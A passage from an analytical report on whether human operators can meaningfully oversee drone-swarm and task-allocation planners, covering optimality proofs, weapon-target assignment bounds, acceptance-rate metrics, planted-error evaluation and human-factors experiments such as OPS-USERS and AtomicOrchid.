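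The operator does not have to trust whoever supplied the prices, because bad prices can make the ceiling too high but never too low. If all the prices are zero, the ceiling is 10 + 9 + 8 = 27, which is valid but too high to prove the plan optimal. The auction's final prices of 7.25, 6.25 and 1.50 give a ceiling of 20.25. Since all the values are whole numbers, no plan can score more than 20, so the 20-point plan is optimal. No prices give a ceiling below 20, so nobody could use them to pass off the 18-point greedy plan as optimal.

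A separate program can also compute prices from the table of values and measure how far the plan falls short, whether the plan came from a bundle algorithm, a neural network or a language model. This requires someone to have the whole table, which may not be the case in a distributed swarm.

The check takes 100 subtractions for ten drones and 2,500 for fifty, so in practice a small program would do the arithmetic. The operator can still check a single row by hand if one pairing puzzles her.

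However, the proof only shows that a plan is optimal according to the table. In the farmhouse example, a price of 6 on the radar truck and 0 on the fuel truck correctly proves that the optimal plan sends the heavy charge to the truck beside the house, but that plan is still a bad one.

### Bounds for weapon-target assignment

Prices work well as a check because the value of pairing a drone with a target does not depend on what the other drones do. This is no longer true when several drones can attack the same target, so a checker has to look at groups of drones instead of single ones.

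In the earlier example with three one-way attack drones, the best plan sends A to target 2 and both B and C to target 1, which leaves an expected surviving value of 2.6. Here the prices are assigned to the drones, with 2 for A and 0.9 each for B and C. For each target and each possible group of attackers, including none, the checker adds the group's prices to the value expected to survive. The lowest total is 2.8 for target 1, with B and C attacking, and 3.6 for target 2, with A alone. Every plan uses all three drones, whose prices add up to 3.8, so no plan can leave less than 2.8 + 3.6 − 3.8 = 2.6.

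This is a valid proof, but it took sixteen sums to cover eight plans. Each extra drone doubles the number of possible groups for every target. Ten drones can form 1,024 groups, and fifty can form more than a million billion. Good software can skip most of these groups, but a person could hardly follow what it does.

In other cases, no set of prices completes the proof. A hypothetical plan that uses half of one group and half of another might leave less surviving value than any real plan, and prices can only be used to prove how good that hypothetical plan is.

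Complexity theory also gives reason to doubt that every optimal plan has a short proof that it is optimal. Weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, so if every optimal plan had a short, easily checked proof that no other plan beats it, the problem classes NP and co-NP would be the same. Most theorists expect that they are different, though nobody has proved it.

When all the weapons are identical, a plan is as easy to check as it is to compute. Each additional weapon sent to a target achieves less than the one before, so a plan is optimal if no single move of a weapon to another target would improve it, which an operator could check by hand.

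With mixed weapons, the same test can badly mislead the operator. The greedy plan in the example sends A to target 1 and the other two drones to target 2, which leaves a surviving value of 3.8. Moving B to target 1 raises this to 4.2, moving C raises it to 6.1, and moving A to target 2 raises it to 10.56. An operator who tried all three of these changes would find each one worse and might reasonably approve the plan. Yet the plan leaves 46% more surviving value than the best one, which she could reach only by moving all three drones at once.

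The operator can usually get a bound on how far the plan is from the best one. A crude bound assumes that every drone could attack both targets. The surviving value would then be 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.66, and no real plan can do better than that. The plan with a surviving value of 2.6 is therefore at most 1.94 from the optimum, but this bound is too loose to be much help. Solvers find far tighter bounds. If a solver reports a plan at 2.6 and a bound of 2.5, at most 0.1 is left to gain. The operator can understand that figure, but she generally has to trust the solver for it or run a second solver.

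A small remaining gap may not deserve much of her attention. If B's real chance of destroying target 1 is 0.7 rather than 0.8, the plan leaves 3.1 instead of 2.6. An error of that size in one input matters more than a solver stopping one or two per cent short of the optimum. When time is limited, questioning the inputs will often be more useful than questioning the optimisation.

### Appropriateness and facts outside the model

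The operator needs only one good reason, such as the inhabited farmhouse, to reject a plan as inappropriate, and she does not have to know the best alternative. Confirming that a plan is appropriate is much harder, because no list contains everything that might matter.

Research on aircraft carriers gives a good example of a fact that a planner lacked. In *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System*, Ryan, Cummings and colleagues (2011) built a tool that lets an officer use an optimiser to reschedule the aircraft, vehicles and crew on a carrier's deck. They had also interviewed naval personnel and collected nine rules of thumb that experienced planners use. They then ran 30 simulated trials of each method to compare schedules made by hand from these rules with schedules made with the optimiser's help.

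In the simpler scenario, a catapult failed while aircraft were taking off. The rules of thumb did significantly better than planning with the optimiser, both in mission time and in how often vehicles on deck came too close to each other. When a crew member steps over a warning line near a catapult, the catapult shuts down until the person has moved on. The results differed because the optimiser treated such a catapult as permanently out of action and planned without it, while the experts' rules were based on the assumption that the person would soon walk away.

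In the harder scenario, all the aircraft were in the air and two had faults, a fuel leak and a hydraulic failure. There was only one landing strip, so the landing order mattered. This time, missions were slightly shorter with the optimiser's help, and there were fewer close approaches. The results were preliminary, and the comparison may partly reflect one flaw that a programmer could fix. They are also more mixed than Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues suggest in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, which cites a study of carrier decks where veterans' rules of thumb outperformed optimisation algorithms.

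Still, the catapult case is a useful one for the question of oversight. Nobody had to recompute the schedule to see what was wrong with it. An officer only had to notice that the new plan had stopped using a working catapult. The tool of Ryan and colleagues shows the current and the proposed timeline together for every aircraft and catapult, so a change of this kind should be visible. (The display compares the new schedule with the old one, however, and cannot show whether a third would be better than both.)

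A drone operator may be in a weaker position than an officer on a carrier. Much of what she knows about the scene comes from the same drone sensors that feed the planner. If those sensors haven't picked up the farmhouse, it may be missing from her screen as well as from the objective function. She knows more than the planner only if she has another source, such as a map, a radio report or experience of the area, or if she recognises something in the video that the software has misread. The commanders who rejected strikes on white pickup trucks in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition were in a position to do this.

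### How well people plan without the machine

For some swarm tasks, people come close to producing the plans themselves, although the claim about oversight also assumes that they cannot. In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Human Control Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, Klein Koerkamp (2017) had 16 graduate students repair delivery plans for simulated fleets. The fleets ranged from 4 drones with 12 customers to 14 drones with 84 customers. Five seconds into each run, one or two drones failed, and the student had six minutes to reassign their customers to the remaining drones, which needed their full payload to serve everyone.

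The students worked on a map. When they selected a drone, the screen showed the area it could reach on its remaining flight time, and colours showed how much payload each drone had left. Most students settled on shifting the routes next to the gap towards it, then shifting the neighbouring routes to fill the space this left, and so on through the fleet.

The students' routes were on average less than 2% longer than those of an optimisation program that had up to 30 hours for each problem. The program found no feasible plan for two of the eight problems. Larger problems took more clicks, but the students did not report significantly more mental effort. Some runs failed because they left out customers or exceeded limits.

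This result is only limited evidence that people can plan better than computers. The program used a search method that does not guarantee the best plan, and there was no bound on how far its routes were from the best possible. In some conditions the students' routes were shorter, probably because the students could send a drone on a detour to avoid a crowded depot. The program could not do this, so it was solving a slightly different problem. The students had also practised on nine training problems, and some were still improving during the experiment.

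The Delft result suggests that a person can judge a plan well when its faults are visible. Crossing routes and a forgotten customer stand out on a map. A table of hit probabilities does not make faults visible in this way, and in the weapon-target example even a person who tested each change on its own would have missed the best plan. I do not expect the Delft result to carry over to weapon pairings without a display that makes their faults similarly visible.

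### Losing track of a machine's schedule

People also learn what is in a plan by making it, so someone who only approves the plan may know it less well, which could matter when something goes wrong. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, tested this with 20 people recruited at a university.

Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble Lego kits. Some participants decided who would do each task. Others chose only their own tasks and left the rest to the robot, and a third group left the whole allocation to it. In every group, the robot put the tasks in order. All participants had three minutes to study the schedule, roughly the time people had needed to allocate the tasks themselves in earlier work. About 200 seconds after the team started, the experimenter stopped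 everything and gave a surprise test on what each team member was doing, had done and would do next.

When the robot had allocated everything, participants made an average of 2.13 mistakes about what the team was doing at that moment, compared with 0.67 when they had chosen their own tasks. They made 7.88 mistakes about the tasks already completed when the robot had allocated everything, compared with 3.38 when they had allocated everything themselves. Participants who had allocated everything were also more confident that they knew what the team was doing.

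This evidence is fairly weak. Each group had only six or seven people on average, and the researchers report no significant difference in what participants knew about the future schedule, which is probably what an operator would most need to know to intervene. The participants were also busy building Lego, while an operator's main job is to watch the plan, and forgetting who fetched a kit is not the same as missing a mistake in the allocation. Still, three minutes of review did not fully make up for having no part in the plan, and a swarm operator will often have less time.

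Keeping people involved by having them allocate the tasks is slow. In the earlier Lego experiment by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 24 people tried all three arrangements. Rescheduling took 315 seconds on average when the person allocated all the tasks, 108 seconds when the person chose only their own, and 30 seconds when the robot did everything. The assembly was also faster with the robot's allocation, at 520 seconds against 582. Most participants preferred to leave the decision to the robot, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing it. They were students and young professionals whose jobs did not depend on the outcome, so factory workers or soldiers may feel differently. Even so, operators may well be glad to give up allocating tasks, although doing it would have kept them informed.

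### Testing the claim about oversight

The claim that nobody can oversee what they could not have computed is strongest when the operator has to compare a plan with its alternatives. Suppose she dislikes one pairing. Before she rejects it, she ought to know what the swarm would do instead. With two drones and a farmhouse, she can work out that swapping the charges loses 1.1 points. With thirty drones, changing one pairing may mean changing a dozen others, and she needs the planner to find out how many points the change would lose. She may be right that the plan has a fault without knowing whether a better one is available. In weapon-target assignment, she cannot even verify the planner's answer without a solver.

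A second argument is that a machine's plan can influence the person who is supposed to judge it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots and a computer tool that suggested routes. They were concerned with brittleness, the tendency of a tool with an incomplete model of the world to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers and examines when the computer's suggestions help or harm planning, and how they change the way people think about the problem.

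*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports that the tool improved people's average performance at finding routes that saved fuel, but made some people perform worse when it was brittle. This is the most direct evidence here on flawed plans, because the other experiments mostly had people make, repair or recall a plan. It is also unexpected evidence against the claim, because pilots and dispatchers know a good deal about flight planning. Many could presumably have found a reasonable route unaided, but that ability did not reliably protect them from a bad suggestion.

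One argument against the claim is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but may be unable to recover them from the product. Similarly, someone who could never have run the auction can check the price proof with nine subtractions. Judging whether a plan is appropriate often requires no computation at all. The officer who knows that a crew member will step away from the catapult has found the error in the schedule, however the optimiser produced it. Taken literally, the claim would also limit oversight to plans that the operator could have made herself in the time available, which are the ones she least needs a planner for.

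An operator can partly check a plan she did not compute. She can reject an allocation for a good reason without being able to produce a better one, and software can check its feasibility for her. But she cannot establish unaided that a large weapon-target plan is optimal, or work out how much her objection will worsen the plan's expected result. For those she depends on the planner or a second program, and if both use the same wrong hit probabilities, their results will match and still be wrong.

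## How often do operators accept plans unchanged, and what does that show?

The unmodified acceptance rate is easy to collect because the software only has to log which plans the operator approves unchanged. The rate depends on the quality of the plans as well as on the operator, so by itself a high rate doesn't show rubber-stamping, nor does a low one show careful review.

Suppose two operators, Maya and Tom, each review the same 100 plans from a planner, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Maya accepts 76 of the sound plans and 4 of the flawed ones. Tom accepts 64 sound plans and 16 flawed ones. Both have an unmodified acceptance rate of 80%, but Tom accepts 80% of the sound plans and 80% of the flawed ones, which is the result he could expect from rejecting one plan in five at random.

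| | Maya | Tom | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified acceptance rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Sound plans accepted | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Flawed plans rejected | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of accepted plans that are flawed | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The share of flawed plans, shown in the last row, is what matters to people on the ground. Maya's review cuts it from 20% to 5%, while Tom's leaves it at 20%.

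If s is the share of plans that are sound, a the share of sound plans that the operator accepts and r the share of flawed plans that she rejects, then

acceptance rate = s · a + (1 − s) · (1 − r)

If 80 of 100 plans are sound, an operator who accepts 80% of the plans could be rejecting all, some or none of the flawed ones. A perfect operator would accept the 80 sound plans and reject the 20 flawed ones. An operator who accepted all 20 flawed plans and rejected 20 sound ones would have the same acceptance rate.

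An operator's acceptance rate can also change because the planner has changed. If an update to the planner raises the number of sound plans from 80 to 95, Maya's acceptance rate rises from 80% to about 91%, although she is no better or worse at telling sound plans from flawed ones. A supervisor who watched only the rate might suspect Maya of automation bias but would not suspect Tom, whose rate would stay at 80%.

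### Counting the two kinds of mistake

An evaluator therefore needs a and r separately. How much each one matters depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Let F be the harm from a flawed plan that goes ahead, and S the harm from needlessly rejecting a sound one. For every 100 plans, the total harm from Maya's mistakes is 4F + 4S. It would be 20F if she accepted everything and 80S if she rejected everything. Her review does less harm than accepting everything as long as S is less than 4F, and less harm than rejecting everything as long as F is less than 19S.

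Tom's mistakes do 16F + 16S of harm. Rejecting every plan would have done less harm if F is more than four times S, and accepting every plan would have done less if F is less than four times S. When a flawed plan could mean a heavy charge next to an inhabited farmhouse, F may well be more than 19 times S. In that case, rejecting every plan would do less harm than even Maya's review, and the commander should not use this planner for such targets.

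An operator can edit a plan without fixing its flaw. Suppose a plan wrongly assigns a heavy charge to a truck beside a farmhouse, and the operator changes only another drone's search route before approving it. The log records the plan as modified, but the flaw remains. An evaluator should count a flawed plan as caught only if the operator rejected it or removed the flaw, and should count an edit that makes a sound plan flawed as an operator error.

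Evaluators also have to decide which plans were flawed, and by what standard. They should exclude infeasible plans, because software can catch those before the operator sees them, and suboptimal weapon-target plans, because the operator usually cannot recognise those without a solver. The fairest test of the operator's judgement is an inappropriate plan whose fault is visible on her screen or follows from something she knows. Evaluators should judge plans using only the information she had at the time, because a sound plan can still end badly.

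### Planted errors and review time

In a real mission, nobody has a list of the flawed plans. The swarm never flies a plan that the operator rejects, so no one learns how it would have turned out, and a flawed plan that she accepts may do no harm that day. The commanders in the Swarm Forge competition who rejected strikes on white pickups made the right decision, but calculating how often they caught flawed proposals would require a count of all such proposals, including any they let through.

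An evaluator can solve this problem by planting known errors in some of the proposed plans, telling operators that this may happen but not when, and blocking the flawed plans from reaching the drones. The share of planted errors that operators catch is an estimate of r. The other plans give an estimate of a, if someone has checked that they are sound.

The estimate of an operator's detection rate is rough unless the exercise includes many planted errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, her score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If she catches all 20, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with the same confidence that she misses fewer than one in a hundred, she would have to catch all of 299 planted errors. Pooling results from many operators could reach that number, but the pooled score would hide differences between individual operators.

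Planted errors may also make people more careful than they normally are. An operator who expects a fault in every fifth plan will probably check plans more closely than one who has just seen 200 sound plans in a row. Keeping planted errors rare makes the test more realistic, but collecting enough of them then takes much longer.

Review time is easier to measure. An operator who approves a plan with ten pairings in half a second cannot have read it in that time. A longer delay is weak evidence of review, since she may have been answering a message. A quick approval can also follow a real review if the operator did her thinking earlier, as happened in one of the experiments below. Review time is more useful when the evaluator compares times for sound and flawed plans. If an operator takes longer over flawed plans but still approves them, she may have noticed that something was wrong without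 being able to identify it, which suggests a problem with the display.

### The OPS-USERS experiment

At MIT, Cummings and colleagues compared people who reviewed a planner's proposals with someone who accepted every one. They used OPS-USERS, the test system mentioned earlier that runs the bundle algorithm. One operator supervised four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to search an area for moving targets, track the ones they found and destroy the hostile ones.

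The planner handled routes and refuelling. The operator classified each new target as hostile, friendly or unknown, gave it a priority, approved missile launches and answered chat messages from a command centre. If she thought the vehicles were neglecting part of the map, she could right-click there to create a search task.

When the planner had a better plan, a button lit up green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened the schedule comparison screen, which showed the current plan as a grey shape, the proposed plan as a green one and a working version that the operator could alter as a blue one. The upper part of each shape showed how much area the vehicles would search, and the lower part showed what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan included. The shape with the most colour was meant to represent the best plan, so that the operator could compare the plans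 at a glance.

To alter the proposal, the operator dragged an omitted task into the middle of the screen, and the planner tried to build a plan that included it. If time or fuel was short, or if other tasks took precedence, the task moved back out. She could accept her own version or the proposal, or keep the current plan.

Operators using OPS-USERS approved only the task list, and the vehicles divided and swapped the tasks among themselves. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) distinguishes the strategic plan, which the operator approves, from the tactical plan, which the vehicles can change by themselves. An acceptance rate from OPS-USERS therefore measures how often operators accepted task lists. It doesn't show that they approved which vehicle did which task, however carefully they studied the proposals.

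After about half an hour of training, each of the 31 participants completed three ten-minute missions, with a prompt to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could typically produce a theoretically better plan every ten seconds, but the researchers withheld the extra plans to keep the intervals fixed.

### Who reviewed the plans

Only 9 of the 31 participants reviewed the plans when prompted, as instructed. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts. The nine changed the proposed plan about 30% of the time, using the working version to make slightly different plans of their own, so they accepted it unchanged about 70% of the time.

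The rate for the other 22 is harder to determine, because a plan that nobody opens is neither accepted nor rejected. A ten-minute mission with a prompt every 30 seconds has about 20 prompts. An operator who opens five of the proposals and accepts them all has an acceptance rate of 100% if the evaluator counts only the plans she opened, and 25% if the evaluator counts every plan offered. A report on operator behaviour should give both figures, along with the number of ignored prompts. Similarly, Clare and colleagues count every opening of the comparison screen as replanning, whatever the operator then decides, so their replanning intervals measure how often operators looked at plans rather than how often the task list changed.

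Operators may have ignored the prompts partly because they disliked the planner's priorities. In surveys after each mission, about 35% of participants were frustrated with the planner. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, quotes one who complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". Another described a conflict between what they wanted the drones to do and what the algorithm had decided. Operators could add or remove tasks, but they could not change the planner's priorities because its objective function was fixed. An operator who disagrees with the objective function may reject plans that are sound by its standard, and such a rejection is not necessarily the operator's error.

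Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that people who played video games tended to collaborate more with the planner, and that poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. None of the nine had military experience, and the participants who did tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively. The results for the nine may therefore not apply to soldiers, the system's intended users.

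### What the nine achieved

For comparison, one person played an obedient operator for 27 missions, nine at each prompt interval. They always opened the comparison screen when prompted, always accepted the proposal and never created a search task. The response usually took less than half a second, which is a useful benchmark for how approval without review appears in a log.

The nine reviewers did better at searching, but not at everything:

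| Reviewers compared with the obedient operator | Prompt every 30 s | Prompt every 45 s | Prompt every 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | More | More | No significant difference |
| Targets found | More | More | More |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The reviewers found over 20% more targets at every interval, and up to 50% more at best. They also covered up to 30% more area with the shorter intervals. At 120 seconds they searched about as much ground as the obedient operator but still found more targets, so they were apparently better at choosing where to look and when to return. The planner could calculate paths only a few waypoints long, because the computation grew exponentially with path length. A person could see that a distant corner of the map was still unsearched and send a vehicle there.

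The researchers could not detect any human contribution to tracking. The planner by itself kept track of known targets 79% to 99% of the time. Rules largely governed the destruction of hostile targets. Once the operator had marked a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it until it received an order to fire, so changing the plan made little difference.

However, the number of targets destroyed is a poor measure of the operator's value in that task. Her approval of each launch is supposed to prevent strikes on the wrong target, and preventing several such strikes would not necessarily mean destroying more hostile targets. Cummings and colleagues themselves regard target identification as a human task for the near future because a mistake would be so serious.

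The prompt interval affected the reviewers and the obedient operator differently. The reviewers searched less area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120, but they did about as well at 45 seconds as at 120. With the obedient operator, the area searched kept growing as the interval got longer, probably because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan and vehicles without other tasks kept searching. Infrequent approvals can therefore improve one measure simply by delaying other work.

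Among the nine, the workload did not differ significantly between the intervals. They were busy for 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance had dropped in earlier research. For the participants as a whole, Cummings, Clare and Hart report that rapid replanning could cause a high workload and lead to worse results. (Clare and colleagues later gave operators a dial for setting the interval themselves.)

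### How far the gain can be credited to review

The 50% figure compares the best third of the participants with a rubber stamp, so it does not measure the general benefit of having a human check the plans. The researchers formed the group of nine after the experiment, based on how people had behaved, and used only their data because they had performed significantly better than the other 22. A typical participant might not have beaten the rubber stamp, and Cummings and colleagues cite earlier evidence that operators who refuse to work with the planner can make the whole system perform worse.

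Besides reviewing plans, the nine could create search tasks, which the obedient operator never did. Adding a search task changes the planner's input rather than correcting a finished plan. A person who added good search tasks and accepted every proposal unchanged might have found as many targets. To separate the effects, the experiment would have needed two more groups, one that could only add search tasks and one that could only edit plans.

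Most importantly for oversight, the researchers did not plant errors in the plans or classify them as sound or flawed. The 30% of plans that the nine changed may have been flawed, or the nine may have preferred something else. The experiment is good evidence that an attentive person can improve a machine's search for targets, but it does not provide a value for r.

### Emergency responders who could refuse

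AtomicOrchid, a game that researchers used to study disaster response, shows more of what happens after a person accepts or overrides an assignment. Players with smartphones act as emergency responders on a university campus, evacuating targets from a virtual radioactive cloud. Each target needs two people with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter for a container of fuel. The planner decides which two players should team up and which target they should rescue, much as a swarm planner allocates drones, except that players can refuse their assignments.

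Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues tried two arrangements in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, with two sessions of each. In one, the planner sent its assignments directly to the responders, while coordinators at a headquarters watched and could only send text messages. In the other, the coordinators had to approve each assignment before it went out and could edit it first.

When the planner sent assignments directly to the responders, they accepted 24 of 51 and rejected 11. For the other 16, at least one of the two team members did not reply. The responders still completed six of these 16, and they failed to complete nine that they had accepted. A log of button presses therefore does not show whether responders carried out the plan.

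Compliance varied greatly with the type of assignment. When a team had just finished one task and the planner gave the same two people another, they complied in 21 of 23 cases. Compliance fell to 50% when people had to split up and form new teams after finishing a task, and to 22% when the new assignment interrupted a task they were already doing. Ten of the 11 rejections were responses to interruptions. In 17 cases the planner assigned someone to team up with a player who was far away, and only one of these assignments succeeded.

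The planner was designed to shorten walking distances and increase the number of targets rescued, and by that standard some of the refused assignments may have been good. It did not account for the trouble of leaving a companion, finding a stranger and arguing about who should go where. One player received two new assignments within seconds while walking towards a target with a teammate, who asked whether the planner knew that they were already busy. The 47% acceptance rate therefore partly reflects the trouble of switching teammates.

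A refusal also affected other people, because the planner ruled out the rejected pairing and computed a new plan for everyone. It prepared for this by working out alternatives for the possible combinations of refusals. Teams elsewhere on the campus could have their tasks changed for no apparent reason. In the earlier calculation, S includes the disruption that a needless rejection causes to everyone else whose task changes.

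### Coordinators who approved and edited

In the arrangement with approval, the planner produced 45 assignments. The coordinators approved 34 (76%) unchanged, changed 11, and created five more themselves. The researchers did not sort the plans into sound and flawed ones beforehand, but they filmed the sessions, and their descriptions show how much the decisions behind an acceptance rate can differ.

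A coordinator took two seconds to approve the planner's proposal to send a team to target 36. The coordinators had been following this team and had agreed more than a minute earlier that target 36 should be next. Because they had made their own decision before they saw the plan, this was a very good review, even though it would have looked careless if judged by review time alone.

In another case, the planner proposed redirecting two responders who were already on their way to a target. One of them had not pressed the accept button, so the planner classed both as available. The coordinator took about six seconds to see what had gone wrong, ticked a box to keep the existing assignment and asked for a new plan. The two responders carried on without learning about the problem. A person is well placed to catch this kind of error, because the responders' movement on the map contradicted the planner's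 data.

A third decision went badly. At the start of a session, a coordinator called the planner's first proposal stupid and replaced three of its four assignments with targets close to the radioactive cloud, reasoning that the responders should get the far ones first. The headquarters later had to cancel two assignments, two players "died" trying to rescue a target from the cloud, and the responders completed only one of the three. Nobody can know how the planner's version would have turned out, but a low acceptance rate made up of overrides like this one would not show that oversight was working well.

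The coordinators also seem to have let some flawed assignments through. Fischer and colleagues describe cases in which they approved the planner's proposals quickly and without discussion, and teams then had to split up unnecessarily. The researchers connect this with automation bias. They also warn that getting people more involved in the planning to prevent it could overburden them. (Both the quick approval of target 36 and these approvals would count as unmodified acceptances.)

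Responders accepted 30 of the 39 assignments that coordinators had approved, compared with 24 of 51 in the earlier sessions without that approval. They completed 28 of the 39, compared with 21 of the 51. Human review may not fully explain the increase, because the researchers had also improved the phone app, which now showed each player's target and teammate on the map. Different people also took part, and with only two sessions of each arrangement, one unusually cooperative group could account for much of the change.

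The higher acceptance rate did not lead to a higher share of rescues either. Responders evacuated 70% of the targets with approval and about 72% without it. Without approval, they ignored or refused many assignments but still reached most of the targets. Approval seems to have reduced the number of wasted instructions, which is useful in an emergency, but the acceptance rate can rise without the mission becoming more successful.

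### Hospital staff with good and bad advice

*Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to measuring a and r. The researchers gave nurses and doctors on a labour and delivery floor high- and low-quality recommendations from either a robot or a computer. The software had learned from expert demonstrations how to make recommendations. The researchers worried that a robot's physical presence would lead people to trust it too readily.

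The staff accepted 90% of the high-quality recommendations. This figure is a value for *a*, the acceptance rate for sound advice alone, so it is not comparable with the 76% for the AtomicOrchid coordinators, which covers both sound and flawed assignments. If half the recommendations on a ward were poor, an *a* of 90% would fit an overall acceptance rate anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how many of the poor ones the staff rejected. The staff trusted bad advice and refused good advice about as often with the robot as with the computer.

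| Setting | What the person decided on | Accepted | Quality known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS-USERS, the nine reviewers | A task list for four vehicles | About 70% unchanged | No |
| AtomicOrchid, coordinators | Two responders for one target | 34 of 45 (76%) unchanged | No |
| AtomicOrchid, responders, sent directly | Their own assignment | 24 of 51 (47%) | No |
| AtomicOrchid, responders, after approval | Their own assignment | 30 of 39 (77%) | No |
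| Labour and delivery floor | A recommendation | 90% of the good ones | Yes |

The third column can't be used to rank how critical operators were because, apart from the difference in quality, the rows count different things. The coordinators' 76% is a rate for single assignments. If they had received plans with four assignments each and had changed each assignment independently with the same probability, they would have accepted only about 33% of the plans unchanged. The real figure would probably be higher because edits come in clusters, as when the coordinator replaced three assignments at once. Still, equally critical operators will tend to accept a plan with thirty pairings unchanged less often than a single pairing, so any comparison between systems has to use the same unit.

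The hospital study also changed the quality of the advice during the experiment, and a similar test would be useful for swarm operators. A planner may produce sound plans for an hour and then get worse because a sensor has failed or the enemy has started using decoys. An operator who has learned to trust the planner needs to notice the change, and her average over the whole mission might not show that she accepted a long run of flawed plans before noticing. Gombolay and colleagues found that people adjusted their reliance more appropriately after such a change when the advice came from the robot than when it came from the computer, which is the opposite of what the worry about robots would suggest.

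## Should operators reassign drones themselves or change what the planner aims for?

An operator who disagrees with part of a plan can correct it in two ways. In direct reassignment, she sets one drone's target or task in the current plan, and the planner rearranges the other drones around that choice. In retuning, she changes the weights in the objective function that the planner uses to score plans, which also affects later plans that she hasn't seen yet.

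### Fixing one pairing

Suppose the operator in the three-drone example wants A on target 1, because A has the best camera and she needs pictures of that target. Fixing this pairing changes the optimal plan as follows:

| Drone | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Target 2 (9 points) | Target 1 (10 points) |
| B | Target 1 (9 points) | Target 3 (2 points) |
| C | Target 3 (2 points) | Target 2 (6 points) |
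| Total | 20 | 18 |

She reassigned only drone A, but all three drones now have new targets. B had to move because A took its target. B could have taken A's old target, with C's unchanged, for a total of 17, but the planner also moved C to gain one more point. An operator who has just briefed someone on what C is about to do might gladly give up that point, but the objective function doesn't count disruption.

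If she dislikes sending B to target 3 and fixes B on target 2, the total falls to 17 and C has only one target left, so she has set the whole plan herself. Each pairing she fixes leaves the planner fewer options, so it can lower the best total but never raise it. With max-sum's totals on her screen, she could decide before making an edit whether the pictures are worth losing two points.

### Changing the weights

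Now suppose she wants A on target 1 because she thinks that target is more important than the planner assumes. She doubles its weight, which changes its values for the three drones from 10, 9 and 8 to 20, 18 and 16. The plan stays the same because it now scores 29, while the best plan with A on target 1 scores 28.

Increasing the weight on target 1 raises every plan's score, because every plan sends some drone there. The higher weight favours sending A over B only because A scores one point more at that target at the original weight. Sending A there loses three points on the other two targets, so the weight has to exceed 3 before the planner makes the change. A flat bonus for attacking target 1 would never move A, however large, because every plan would earn it.

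This control could easily seem broken to the operator. She doubles the weight and sees no effect, then moves it slightly past 3 and all three drones change targets at once.

Setting the weight to 3.5 gives the operator the same plan as fixing the pairing, but the new weight can also change later plans. Suppose target 1 is a radar truck and the new weight applies to all radars. An hour later, one remaining drone can attack either a radar worth 4 points or a command vehicle worth 10. With the original weights it would attack the command vehicle, but the radar now counts for 14, so the drone attacks the radar. This saves the operator an edit if she thinks radars are that important, but she didn't intend it if she chose 3.5 only because it was the first setting that moved drone A.

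Weights are also a poor way to prohibit an action. In the farmhouse example, sending the heavy charge to the truck beside the house scores 1.1 points more than the alternative, so a penalty of 2 points prevents it. But if both trucks were worth ten times as much, the advantage would be 11 points and the same penalty would be too small. A commander who wants to rule out such strikes entirely needs a constraint that forbids heavy charges within a set distance of any house. Like a weight, the constraint applies to later plans, but a target's value cannot override it.

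### The Southampton experiment

Ramchurn and colleagues tested direct reassignment in 2015 with 40 people from university departments, most of them computer science undergraduates. Participants worked in pairs, with one person planning on a map while the other watched the drones' camera feeds and labelled targets. Each pair had six simulated drones and up to ten minutes to find 20 hidden targets, with only rough hints about where to look.

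Every pair did four runs. In two, the person at the map assigned each drone by hand, clicking on the drone and then on a task. In the other two, the max-sum planner proposed an allocation on request. The person could change it by giving a drone another task, and the planner then rearranged the rest. In one run of each kind, three drones dropped out one by one at unexpected moments. In the run with the planner, it proposed a new plan after each loss, which the person could check and change before putting it into effect.

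| Average per run | By hand, no losses | With max-sum, no losses | By hand, three drones lost | With max-sum, three drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual allocations | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Self-rated workload | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The planner thus took over about four fifths of the allocations, but the pairs did not find significantly more targets with it. People rated their workload higher with the planner when all the drones kept flying, and slightly lower when some dropped out. One likely reason is that watching and correcting a planner is also work, so using one reduces workload only when there is a lot of replanning to do.

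After losses, pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 by hand, but results with the planner varied greatly between pairs. The difference was significant only for tasks that sent a drone to a single point, not for area searches or for all tasks together. The pairs also got worse as the session went on, apparently from fatigue, and with each method they always did the run with losses second. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of losing drones from that of fatigue. The comparison between hand allocation and max-sum is fairer, because half the pairs started with each.

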